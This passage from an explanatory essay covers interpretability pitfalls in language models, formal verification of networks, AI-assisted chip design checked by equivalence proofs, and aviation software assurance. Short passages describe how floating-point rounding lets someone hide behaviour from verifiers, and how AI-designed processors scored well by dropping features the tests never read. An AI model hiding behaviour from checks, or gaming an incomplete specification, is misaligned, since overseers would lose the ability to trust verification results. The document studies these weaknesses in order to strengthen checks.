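Testing one part at a time accounts for only 1 of the 5 units, and *b* seems to have no effect. If both values were 5, neither part would seem to have any effect, even though the output depends only on them.

The IOI heads behave much like this. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-2 Small normally favours the right name by 2.57 logits, and that removing the three main name movers changes this by only 0.28. Eight other heads, called backup name movers, compensate for the loss. Removing all eleven together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

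To measure such *self-repair*, Rushing and Nanda compare a head's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the correct token's logit, with the drop in that logit when they ablate the head. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for 0.3. One would expect the drop to be at least as large as the direct effect, because an ablation can also disrupt later parts. *The Hydra Effect* found that the drop was smaller for most prompts and layers of a model with 7 billion parameters. The model had developed this redundancy even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches parts off during training and so rewards having backups.

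Layer normalisation produces some of the compensation without a second part taking over. Removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so layer normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head of a small model on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect. The divisor shrank on about 91% of these tokens with resample ablation and on all of them with zero ablation. They estimate that this mechanism may explain 30% of self-repair.

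They doubted that the rest had a single explanation, because the amount varied greatly from token to token. Ahmad and colleagues propose one, which is that some later parts always push against the main signal, so ablating the main part also removes this opposition. Suppose the main part contributes 5 and a *counterweight* contributes −0.4 times as much, or −2, for a total of 3. Ablating the main part removes both contributions, so the output falls by 3 instead of 5. The formula would give a self-repair of 2, although no part has taken over.

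Gradually weakening the signal can distinguish the two accounts. A backup that switches on after a failure should do nothing until the signal is nearly gone, while a counterweight should change linearly as the signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four language models that judged whether statements were true. Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 changed roughly linearly, with 52 opposing the main signal and 16 reinforcing it. Lines fitted at three levels of weakening also predicted the responses at intermediate levels fairly well.

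This is good evidence that counterweights are common, but weaker evidence that they explain self-repair everywhere. The 81 were chosen because they promote or suppress words related to truth, and the lines held only within the main neurons' normal range of values. In GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that could be tested were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in the cases they checked. That is far less than Rushing and Nanda estimated, but the two studies used different models and tasks.

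### Directions that look important but are not normally used

Because a feature can be a direction across many neurons, researchers also patch single directions and leave the rest of a layer alone. One method, *distributed alignment search* (DAS), uses gradient descent to find a direction whose patching changes the answer as intended. Makelov and colleagues showed that it can find directions the network does not seem to use. Their explanation involves two kinds of *subspace*, or set of directions:

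- A subspace is **causally disconnected** if setting it to any value leaves the output unchanged.
- A subspace is **dormant** if swapping in its value from another ordinary input hardly changes the output, although some other value would change it substantially.

They illustrate this with a network that copies a number *x*. It has three hidden values, (*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃) = (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃. The value *h*₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The value *h*₂ is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. Only *h*₃ carries *x* to the output.

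Patching from *x* = 5 into *x* = 1 along the diagonal between *h*₁ and *h*₂ raises *h*₁ + *h*₂ from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each, so (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The diagonal therefore seems to carry the number, although the network never sends the number through *h*₂. The disconnected value, *h*₁, determined the size of the change, and the dormant value, *h*₂, passed it to the output.

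Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They patched between IOI prompts with the two names in opposite orders and measured what percentage of the logit gap between the right and wrong names disappeared. A figure above 100% means the wrong name had the higher logit, on average, after patching.

| What they patched | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|
| One direction in the neurons of layer 8 | 46.7% |
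| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| All the neurons of layer 8 | −8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% |

Patching all the neurons slightly strengthened the right answer, while patching one direction among them removed nearly half of the gap. The three results were similar in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so such an effect does not show that the layer has learned anything about the task. Many such directions can exist because the layer's 3,072 neurons write to only 768 numbers in the stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activity have no effect on it.

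Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that the patch with the 46.7% effect changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. By the same measure, a drop in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that half of the gap is a lot for one part, because several parts usually share a task.

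Wu and colleagues also object that *h*₃, the value that carries the number, fails the test. After they remove the disconnected part of its direction, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5. However, their calculation also shortens the direction. If the patch uses the remaining direction at full length, as the original test requires, it gives 5. The diagonal also gives 5, so the test can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the labels in the toy example artificial, since rotating the hidden values puts the diagonal in the role of *h*₃. The toy network shows how the effect can arise, but the comparison with the whole layer and the experiment with random weights are much better evidence that it occurs in GPT-2.

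*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains that patching one direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if patching the rest has the opposite effect. This is because the effects of patching a state's perpendicular parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching all of it. In Makelov's case, the rest of the layer would have to contribute about −55%.

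DAS tends to find such directions when its training rewards ever larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested it on the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. In a small Qwen model that judged film reviews, patching only the learned direction had three times this effect. When they changed only the training objective, so that it rewarded matching the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. The direction may still carry some of the information, but its unusually large effect is not evidence that it isolates the feature more cleanly.

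### Parts that matter only together or only rarely

Suppose the output is *a* × *b*, with both values 0 on one prompt and 1 on another. Patching either value alone from the second prompt into the first leaves the output at 0, so both parts look irrelevant. Patching either value alone from the first prompt into the second changes the output from 1 to 0, so each part seems responsible for the whole effect.

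*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and Mueller, 2026) shows that activation patching always mixes a part's own effect with its interactions with other parts. In the IOI circuit, these interactions hid some parts and made others look too important. They are negligible if the model is nearly linear between the original and patched values, but grow as those values get further apart. Parts that work only together can be hard to detect even in simple systems. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) built a network with a known structure and tried to recover that structure from the results of many interventions. The method found the redundant parts but did not reliably find those that needed each other.

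A part may also matter on only a few inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits matched their models worst. The three were the IOI circuit, one that names the next argument in a Python function's description, and one that completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year. For each circuit, the paper paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 others that supplied the values for resample ablation, which gave a million pairs. The table shows the *KL divergence* between the circuit's and the model's predictions, which is 0 when they are identical.

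| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python arguments | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Many of the worst IOI prompts involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit that are usually inactive. The prompts mentioned only eight different objects, so other objects might do the same. In seven of the ten worst cases for Python arguments, the ablation values came from the same prompt, which had an argument called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the word wasn't in the prompt it was completing. The circuit for years did better, and its most likely answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

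The averages are high partly because the test was severe. In the original IOI data, the two prompts of a pair differed only in the names they used. In this test they could also differ in the place and the object, so the ablated parts brought in more unrelated information.

### The same methods on a known chip

Researchers seldom know the right answer when they study a trained network, so it helps to test these methods on a machine people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied common neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and games consoles. They removed its transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games.

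Some transistors were necessary for only one game, such as Donkey Kong. These transistors do elementary jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, which one game happened to need in a way that the others did not. The experiment showed which transistors each game needed, but not what they did. A neuroscientist with similar results for a brain might wrongly conclude that the parts specialise in one behaviour. A neuron that a language model needs for only one tested behaviour may likewise have a more general job.

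### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

A sparse autoencoder's sum of dictionary directions never quite equals the model's internal vector:

vector = sum of dictionary directions + remainder

The part of the vector that the dictionary leaves out can be small and still matter. Suppose this remainder makes up 9% of the vector's squared length. If the next layer depends mainly on the vector's component in the remainder's direction, the dictionary explains little of what that layer does, even though it accounts for the other 91% of the squared length.

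Arora and colleagues call the remainder an uninterpretable error term. When they tested circuits made of dictionary directions, they followed the usual practice of including the remainder in a circuit if its estimated influence was large enough. Such a circuit can pass a faithfulness test partly because of a component that nobody has explained.

There is evidence that the remainder, which the dictionary misses, includes something the model uses. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that replacing GPT-2 Small's internal vectors with an autoencoder's version of them changed the model's predictions considerably more than random changes of the same size did.

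### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Suppose a network reports whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Its neuron P is active if at least one input is on, its neuron Q is active if both are, and its output is P − Q. One person says that the network checks for "at least one" and then excludes "both". Another says that it treats an inactive P as "neither" and an active Q as "both", and reports "exactly one" in the remaining case. The two describe different steps, but they predict the same result for every possible experiment on P and Q.

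Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found this kind of ambiguity at every stage of the process. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and the same circuit could have more than one interpretation. The network could also match several algorithms, and the same algorithm could match different subspaces of the network.

The ambiguity is harmless if the explanations agree about everything an inspector cares about, as they do for P and Q. It is more serious if they agree on the tested inputs but disagree on others. Méloux and colleagues suggest that one could pragmatically require only that an explanation lets people predict or control the network. An inspector can apply this standard by checking whether an explanation correctly predicts the result of an experiment that was not used to find the explanation. A correct prediction rules out explanations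 that predict a different result, but others may remain.

### What better checks cost

Most of these errors have a known remedy, and some of the remedies are cheap:

| Possible error | Check | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The result depends on the value used for ablation | Repeat it with zero, mean and resampled values | About three times as many runs |
| A learned direction opens an unused route | Patch the whole layer too, and remove the direction's disconnected part | A few more runs |
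| A circuit reproduces only the successes | Score the model's errors separately | Many prompts, if errors are rare |
| The autoencoder's remainder matters | Run the model without the remainder | One more run per input |

Checking errors can require a lot of data because a model may make few of them. When Zhang and colleagues tested their extended IOI circuit on 26,000 new prompts, GPT-2 Small got only 225 wrong.

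To find parts that compensate for one another, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of ablating each head, first in the intact model and then after removing the main heads. The heads whose effect grows most are the likely backups. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that examined only the intact model. With 141 candidate heads, it takes 284 passes through the test prompts. But the researcher must already know which heads are the main ones. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the method's accuracy in ranking backups fell to about 40%, which is worse than guessing.

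Without such a starting point, a researcher has to test combinations. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. *AtP* (2024) describes a method that takes less computation. The method patches random groups of parts, then compares the average effect of groups that contain a given part with the average effect of groups that do not. The estimate is unbiased only if the parts do not interact, so it is least reliable for finding parts that matter only together.

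Testing for rare failures requires large samples. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that about 1,300 random inputs are enough to put an upper limit, with 95% confidence, on how badly a circuit does on all but the worst 5% of inputs. Covering all but the worst 0.1% with 99.9% confidence takes about 31,000. These limits apply only to inputs drawn the same way as the sample, and they do not limit how badly the circuit can do on the excluded worst cases.

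## Checking behaviour without understanding the parts

Random testing can miss the rarest failures, however many inputs are tested. *Formal verification* avoids this problem by proving that a stated property holds for every input in a given set, and it doesn't require anyone to know what the parts are for. It works very well for many digital circuits, including ones rewritten by an AI model. For neural networks, it has mostly proved narrow properties of an idealised network, and the network that actually runs can behave differently.

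### Following a range instead of an input

Researchers often try to prove that an image classifier is *robust*, meaning that it gives the same label to every picture within a small distance of a given one. Testing all those pictures is impractical because there are too many. If each of the 784 pixels in a small picture of a digit can be slightly darker, slightly lighter or unchanged, there are about 10³⁷⁴ of them.

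*Bound propagation* deals with all of them at once. It sends a range of values through the network and calculates the lowest and highest value that each step could produce. Take a network with one input, *x*, and two neurons, P and Q:

P = max(0, *x* + 1)

Q = max(0, *x* − 1)

output = P − Q

Suppose the output is the score for "stop sign" minus the score for the closest rival, so the label stays "stop sign" as long as the output is above 0. If *x* can be anything from 1 to 2, P lies between 2 and 3, and Q lies between 0 and 1. The output, P − Q, is therefore at least 2 − 1 = 1, which proves that the label stays the same for all of these infinitely many inputs. The proof doesn't require knowing what P and Q respond to.

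If *x* ranges from 0 to 3, P lies between 1 and 4 and Q between 0 and 2, so the lower bound is 1 − 2 = −1 and the proof fails. The label is still safe, because the real output never falls below 1. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest P, which occurs when *x* is 0, with the highest Q, which occurs when *x* is 3.

One remedy is to split the range into 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 3. The same method gives a lower bound of 1 on each piece, which proves the property for the whole range. Another remedy is to carry formulas forward instead of numbers. Wherever *x* is above 1, P − Q is (*x* + 1) − (*x* − 1), which is exactly 2. Both remedies take more computation, and in a large network the number of pieces can double with every neuron that might be either on or off.

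Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, classify verifiers by soundness and completeness. A verifier is *sound* if the property it checks holds whenever it returns "true", which is what anyone relying on a proof needs most. It is *complete* if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. Bound propagation is sound in exact arithmetic but not complete, as the range from 0 to 3 showed. A program that searches for a counterexample and returns "true" if it finds none is complete but not sound. It never rejects a safe network, but it may accept an unsafe one because it didn't search well enough.

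### Proofs about a network that nobody runs

Verifiers normally model a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers when they run it. Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that this rounding can make a proof false. They trained networks to resist adversarial changes to images of digits and small photographs, then checked them with MIPVerify, a verifier that is supposed to be complete. They found pairs of similar images that the running network labelled differently, although the verifier had ruled out such pairs.

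The counterexamples also depended on the software. PyTorch, a common program for running networks, can compute the same layer in several ways, and each rounds differently. Jia and Rinard tested five of them, two on ordinary processors and three on graphics chips, and had to look for counterexamples to each one separately.

Each of these pictures was unusually close to the boundary between two labels, so an error in the last few digits could push it across. Requiring a safety margin is sensible for a network from a trusted source, since rounding errors of a millionth are too small to matter against a proven lower bound of 1. But somebody still has to prove that the errors stay that small, and in a network from an untrusted source they may not. Jia and Rinard also misled another verifier, CROWN, by choosing the network's design and weights themselves, and they warn that ad hoc patches cannot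 solve the problem.

A more careful verifier allows for its own rounding by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Szász and colleagues prove that this is still not enough. Such bounds are certain to contain the exact result, but the running network may produce a different one. One of their examples involves only three numbers. The usual 64-bit format cannot store 2⁵³ + 1, so the outcome depends on the order of the steps:

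- **In the verifier:** 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1. Nothing needs rounding, so the lower and upper bounds are both exactly 1.
- **In the running system:** 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0, because the computer rounds the first sum down to 2⁵³.

The verifier would prove that the result is at least 1, but the running system would return 0. A verifier with unlimited precision would make the same mistake, since the exact answer is 1.

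Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish *theoretical soundness*, which concerns the exact network, from *practical soundness*, which concerns the deployed one. The two corresponding properties are:

in theory: *f*(*x*) ≥ 0 for every *x* in *D*

in practice: *z* ≥ 0 for every *x* in *D* and every *z* in *r*(*x*, *E*)

*D* is the set of inputs, *f* is the exact network, and *E* is everything about the environment that affects the arithmetic, such as the hardware, the number format and the order of operations. The deployed network, *r*, gives a set of possible results rather than one, because parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order each time. There are more than 34 million ways to group the additions for just ten numbers, and a single neuron in a large model adds up thousands. This helps explain why Szász and colleagues consider practical soundness much harder to compute.

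Szász and colleagues also showed that someone can hide behaviour which appears only in a particular environment, and none of the verifiers they tested was safe against this. They know of no existing method that is sound when the order of operations can vary.

Existing proofs still have value. The most dramatic failures involved networks that someone had built to deceive a verifier, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce one by accident. But a system can depend on inexact arithmetic even when nobody intended to deceive. Foerster's digit network computed by underflow, so a proof about a version with exact arithmetic would apply to a different function.

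Both papers point to a solution, which is to use *fixed-point* arithmetic instead of floating-point. Every number is then a whole multiple of some fixed unit, and the rounding error has a known limit. Fixed-point numbers also add up to the same total in any order, as long as no intermediate total leaves the permitted range. This condition matters for a model such as EGG, which relies on clipping.

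Even a proof of robustness that is sound in practice would show only that a network gives the same label to a given picture and all the pictures near it, and that label could be wrong. Proving that a network recognises stop signs would require an exact definition of which arrays of pixels show a stop sign, and nobody has one.

### Circuits with an exact job

Designers of digital circuits often do have an exact definition. An adder must produce the sum of its two inputs, for all inputs, and there is nothing more to say about its logical behaviour. If someone proposes a strange new adder, the old one can serve as the specification, and the question becomes whether the two ever give different results. Answering it is called *equivalence checking*. Here are two circuits that report whether exactly one of two inputs is on:

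| *a* | *b* | Old: (*a* and not *b*) or (*b* and not *a*) | New: (*a* or *b*) and not (*a* and *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Checking all four rows of the truth table is enough to show that two circuits with two one-bit inputs behave the same. For circuits that take two 32-bit numbers, the table would have 2⁶⁴ rows, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need almost 600 years. Verification tools therefore try to prove that the circuits' outputs always match. A common method is to connect each pair of matching outputs to a gate that gives 1 only if they differ, and then prove that no input can make any of these gates give 1. The proof is equally valid whether an engineer, an evolutionary algorithm or a language model designed the new circuit.

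Chip companies now use this kind of check on changes that AI models propose. In November 2026 OpenAI described how its models helped design Jalapeño, its first chip for running AI models. The team estimates that the models' proposals reduced the area of the basic logic cells by about 13% in the vector unit and 10% in the matrix unit. Most of the savings came from ordinary arithmetic parts. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. The changes worked in the manufactured chips.

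OpenAI's models also rewrote circuits in the main graphics chip of the chipmaker AMD, improving it by up to 14% on measures of power, performance and area. For each rewrite, the model ran chip-design software from Synopsys to verify that the circuit still behaved as before. AMD has included some of these changes in a design it sent for manufacturing.

A logical proof assumes that every signal is a clean 0 or 1, which was false on Thompson's chip. Engineers therefore run further tests on commercial chip designs before manufacture, checking that each signal will settle in time for the next tick of the clock (timing analysis) and that neighbouring wires won't disturb one another (signal integrity analysis). These tests cover the kinds of physical effect that Thompson suspected behind his grey cells. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said in an interview for Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how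 AI should be used’* (2026) that the company used the standard tools at this stage because "there's no real alternative today".

A circuit can pass all these tests and still be inefficient, since the specification covers only what the circuit computes. According to Tom's Hardware, a revised version of Jalapeño delivers up to 25% more performance per watt than the original, which suggests that the first version contained oversights. Nobody has said whether people or models were responsible for them.

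An incomplete specification causes more trouble, as another of OpenAI's experiments illustrates. It asked five models to design fast versions of two small open-source processors. With comparable budgets, all five scored higher when they started from written requirements than when they improved the existing design. OpenAI partly attributes this to the requirements, which let the models omit features of the original processors that did little for speed on the test programs, such as performance counters and some instructions. A formal comparison with the original would have exposed a missing counter. The experiment instead checked the designs' outputs in simulation, where omitting a counter that no test reads would not lower the score.

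### Did the engineers understand the changes?

Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* quotes Brockman, OpenAI's president, as doubting that any of the changes to Jalapeño were beyond human designers. The company's experts looked at them afterwards and said, "Yeah, this was on my list", but the list had some 20 items and would have taken them another month. Ho likewise describes the models as making a small team of good engineers faster, and does not mention any changes that the team failed to understand.

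So the case is weak evidence about how people cope with circuits they cannot understand. It does show that the check did not rely on understanding the circuit. An engineer who recognises a trick from a list of ideas may still overlook the one input for which it fails, but an equivalence check covers that input too.

### Radio chips with shapes nobody would draw

Researchers at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology have made radio chip parts that are much closer to being incomprehensible. These metal structures filter, split and match high-frequency signals. Engineers usually begin with a familiar shape, such as a coil or a line of a certain length, and adjust its dimensions. In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives*, Karahan, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead start from the behaviour they want and let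 a program find a shape without a template.

The goal is a set of *scattering parameters*, as in *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, an earlier paper from the same line of work. These parameters specify how much of a wave entering at one connection, or port, comes out at each of the others, and how much is reflected. For example, a structure might transmit 0.9 of a wave's amplitude at some frequency and reflect 0.3. Power is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so 81% of the power gets through, 9% is reflected, and the remaining 10% is lost as heat or radiation. A designer can set such targets for every frequency of interest.

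The program then searches for a pattern of metal that meets the targets. Calculating the electromagnetic field of every candidate would take far too long, so a neural network trained on simulated examples predicts the scattering parameters instead. This lets the search try many patterns and produce designs in minutes. A full simulation can then check the promising designs before anybody manufactures them.

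Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* reports that many of the generated designs did not work and people had to correct them. Kaushik Sengupta, who leads the Princeton group, compares these failures to the hallucinations of language models. But the group also had working chips made, and they outperformed existing designs in measurements. Princeton University (2025) says the layouts often "defy intuition".

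Live Science's headline cuts Sengupta's quotation short. In The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, the sentence continues "but they can work better". Sengupta was describing structures that look random, so a designer cannot say what one corner contributes or predict the effect of changing it. The ordinary equations of electromagnetism describe these shapes as well as they describe a coil, and anyone can simulate them. Karahan and colleagues published the method, so Live Science's subtitle is wrong to say it is "unclear how" the designs came about. The Live Science article itself notes that conventional chips of this kind are often too complex for anyone to understand fully.

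Not understanding the metal structures does little harm because they are *linear*, meaning that a structure's response to two waves together is the sum of its responses to each wave alone. Measuring a structure at all the relevant frequencies therefore also determines how it responds to any mixture of them. The rest of the circuit interacts with the structure almost entirely through its ports, so these measurements cover nearly everything that matters. Transistors are not linear, so the amplifiers built around these structures need the usual wider range of tests.

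Thompson's evolved circuit had none of these advantages, so he and Layzell had to analyse its loops before they could say anything useful about its long-run behaviour.

### Aircraft software and the purpose of every line

Aviation takes the opposite approach to the Princeton group and requires developers to show what each piece of software is for. The main standard is DO-178C, which the American organisation RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE calls ED-12C. Developers break down what the system must do into high-level requirements, then into low-level ones detailed enough to program from. They must be able to trace each requirement to code and tests, and the code back to a requirement. The rules are strictest for software whose failure could cause a catastrophe.

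Testing alone could not show that the software was safe enough. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure less than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years on a single aircraft. The standard therefore focuses largely on how developers wrote the software and whether they can account for all of it.

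Developers also measure which code the requirement-based tests have exercised. Consider a line that sounds an alarm if the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition matters by itself:

| Aircraft low? | Gear up? | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | On |
| No | Yes | Off |
| Yes | No | Off |

Comparing the first two rows shows that height makes a difference, and comparing the first and last shows the same for the gear. If the tests leave some code unexercised, the developers must find out why. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may serve no requirement. The standard calls code that serves no requirement *extraneous code*. This includes *dead code*, which can never run and which developers normally have to remove. They may keep *deactivated code*, such as a function for a different model of aircraft,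 if it has a documented purpose and they can show that it won't switch on by accident.

A neural network can pass this system's checks even though they don't cover what determines its behaviour. The program that runs it consists of a few operations, such as multiplying, adding and replacing negative numbers with zero, and each is easy to trace to a requirement. But the network's behaviour depends on its weights, and no weight has a requirement of its own. If an engineer could break down "find the runway in this picture" into low-level requirements, an ordinary program could carry them out.

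Coverage also loses its meaning. In the network with neurons P and Q, the two inputs *x* = −2 and *x* = 2 are enough to exercise each neuron both on and off. A few tests may likewise exercise nearly all of a large network's code, but an inspector would learn little from them about how it behaves on the inputs in between. The rule about purposeless code would also be risky, because an inspector who followed it on Thompson's chip would have deleted the grey cells.

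The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a substitute that it calls *learning assurance*. Its guidance for machine learning, in the second edition of 2024, covers systems that assist people or work together with them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. Instead of a purpose for each weight, it asks developers for evidence about the data and about the network as a whole. They must:

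- define the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, such as the permitted range of weather and light;
- show that the training and test data are correct and represent that whole domain;
- measure how well the network does on separate test data, and how stable it is when its inputs change slightly;
- repeat the checks after converting the network to run on the aircraft's own hardware;
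- monitor the system in use, so that it can respond when conditions fall outside the domain.

The agency also asks for explanations suited to the people who need them, such as pilots and accident investigators. In November 2025 it proposed similar but more formal specifications. A joint committee of EUROCAE and the American organisation SAE has drafted a matching industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for networks that finish learning before approval and do not change in service.

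Checking again on the final hardware directly addresses the problem that Szász and colleagues describe, although a test on sample inputs is much weaker than the proof they want. The whole approach depends on the operational design domain. For a camera system that detects runways, a developer can list the weather, angles and times of day, and collect pictures of each. Anything missing from the list will probably be missing from both the training and test data, so good test results will not reveal the gap. A system that relied on a shortcut, as in the portable X-ray machine example, could pass all these checks if the data came from a single airport.

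### Applying the same standard to language models

A check can replace understanding when three conditions hold. The specification must be complete, so that any system that meets it is acceptable. The description that people check must match the running system in every respect that affects the property being checked. A proof, or a manageable number of measurements, must cover all the relevant inputs. The rewritten circuits for AMD come close to meeting all three conditions, with timing and signal tests supporting the second.

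Engineers can prove some very simple properties of a general-purpose language model without knowing anything about its weights. If the surrounding program sets the probability of one token to zero before each choice, the model will never write that token. But people care about properties such as "does not help anyone make a poison", which no list of forbidden tokens captures. A recipe can use ordinary words, another language or a code, and the same words may be harmless in a history of medicine. Developers can write guidelines, but guidelines need interpretation, so they are not exact enough for a theorem.

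The hardware and arithmetic are less of an obstacle in principle, since a developer could run a model in fixed-point arithmetic and fix the order of every step. But companies have good reasons to serve the same model on different hardware and in different number formats, and to process requests in batches whose size changes with demand, which can alter the order of additions. A proof would have to hold for all these arrangements, or the company would have to give some of them up. Modern models also act through search engines, other programs and other people's computers, and a complete description would have to include those.

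Coverage is the hardest condition to meet. Even GPT-2 can receive about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of 100 tokens. Bound propagation could in theory check many of these at once, but a transformer's operations make the bounds very loose. Suppose the bounds guarantee only that the length of the residual stream vector is between 1 and 100. After layer normalisation, a component that was exactly 1 could be anything from 0.01 to 1. The next layer takes in this uncertainty and adds its own, and after dozens of layers the method can rarely rule anything out. Splitting the range worked with two neurons, but it is much harder with the hundreds of thousands that a language model can have.

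OpenAI and AMD verified each new circuit that the language model proposed, so they did not need to verify the model itself. Each circuit has an exact job and a limited number of inputs, and a wrong proposal would have wasted only the time taken to reject it. The same method suits any task in which a program can check the answer completely. It does not work for advice, summaries or decisions made on someone's behalf, where confidence has to come from a track record or from some knowledge of what happens inside the model.

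## Making systems use parts that people can follow

When no program can check a system's behaviour completely, it helps to know what happens inside the system. Developers can make this easier by restricting what the optimiser may use. They can require a circuit to run on a clock, remove most of a network's connections, or route its calculation through steps with agreed meanings. Each restriction has drawbacks, and an optimiser can sometimes satisfy a restriction without making the system easier to understand.

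### Clocks and modules for evolved circuits

A clock makes a circuit easier to follow because each part waits until the others have settled. To test what a circuit can lose through this constraint, Thompson and colleagues evolved a controller for a wheeled robot that had to stay away from walls. The robot had a sonar on each side. Each sonar's output stayed high until the echo returned, so a longer pulse meant a more distant wall. An engineer would use timers to measure the pulses, a clocked controller to choose the speeds, and more circuits to drive the motors. Thompson's group instead connected the sonars and motors directly to a tiny circuit with 32 bits of memory. Evolution set the clock's speed and which signals had to wait for it.

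After 35 generations the robot avoided walls well. In one successful circuit, a clock ticking nine times a second controlled the timing of the motor outputs but not the sonar inputs. All three runs in which the clock controlled every signal failed, while three runs in which it controlled none produced robots that avoided walls, but much less well. These were only six runs, and the clocked circuits lacked the timers an engineer would have added, so requiring a clock may make the circuit larger rather than make the robot worse.

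Building circuits from larger modules, such as adders instead of single gates, gives them parts that people can recognise and leaves fewer designs to search. But each mutation then changes more of the circuit at once, so there may be no small improvements for a gradual search to follow. Modules can also arise without anyone imposing them, as they did when Kashtan and Alon repeatedly switched the search between related goals.

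### Scoring each candidate under several conditions

Another approach leaves the structure free but tests each design under varied conditions, so that a design scores badly if it depends on any one of them. Such dependence can be strong. When Thompson's group gave the gates in their simulated slow oscillator new random delays, the circuit worked no better than a random one.

Suppose circuit A scores 1.0 on one chip and 0.4 on another, while circuit B scores 0.8 on both. A search that tests circuits only on the first chip selects A. A search that averages the two scores selects B, by 0.8 to 0.7, and so does one that counts only the worse score, by 0.8 to 0.4.

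Thompson planned to test each candidate circuit on about ten chips from separate batches, using heat pumps to hold them at different temperatures and running them at different supply voltages. The chips would work in parallel, so testing a candidate would take no longer than before. He tried a smaller version in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (Thompson, 1998). Starting from the final population of tone circuits, he continued evolving them on five chips, which he kept at the limits of the conditions he wanted the circuit to tolerate. Some robustness evolved in four out of five cases.

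In a later experiment, described in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, Thompson and Layzell (2000) also provided a 6 MHz clock signal, which the circuit did not have to use. The evolved circuit used the clock, and an ordinary digital simulation reproduced its behaviour exactly, which they had never achieved with the original tone circuit. The experiment did not require a digital design, but one probably evolved because stray electrical effects differ between chips, so designs that relied on them scored lower, while the clock and the logic values were the same everywhere.

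An engineer still would not have designed the new circuit this way, because it was full of transient signals. But people could study it in a simulator, without attaching probes that might disturb it. The method's main weakness is that it protects only against the conditions somebody thought to vary, and nobody would have thought to include Layzell's soldering iron.

### Transformers with very few connections

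For language models, the most direct restriction is to remove connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with few connections cannot easily spread one concept across many parts of the model.

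After each training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. If it can keep two of the weights 0.9, −0.1, 0.3 and −1.2, it keeps 0.9 and −1.2. The model starts with all its weights, and the number kept falls gradually over the first half of training. The program still calculates slopes for the weights at zero, so a removed connection can return.

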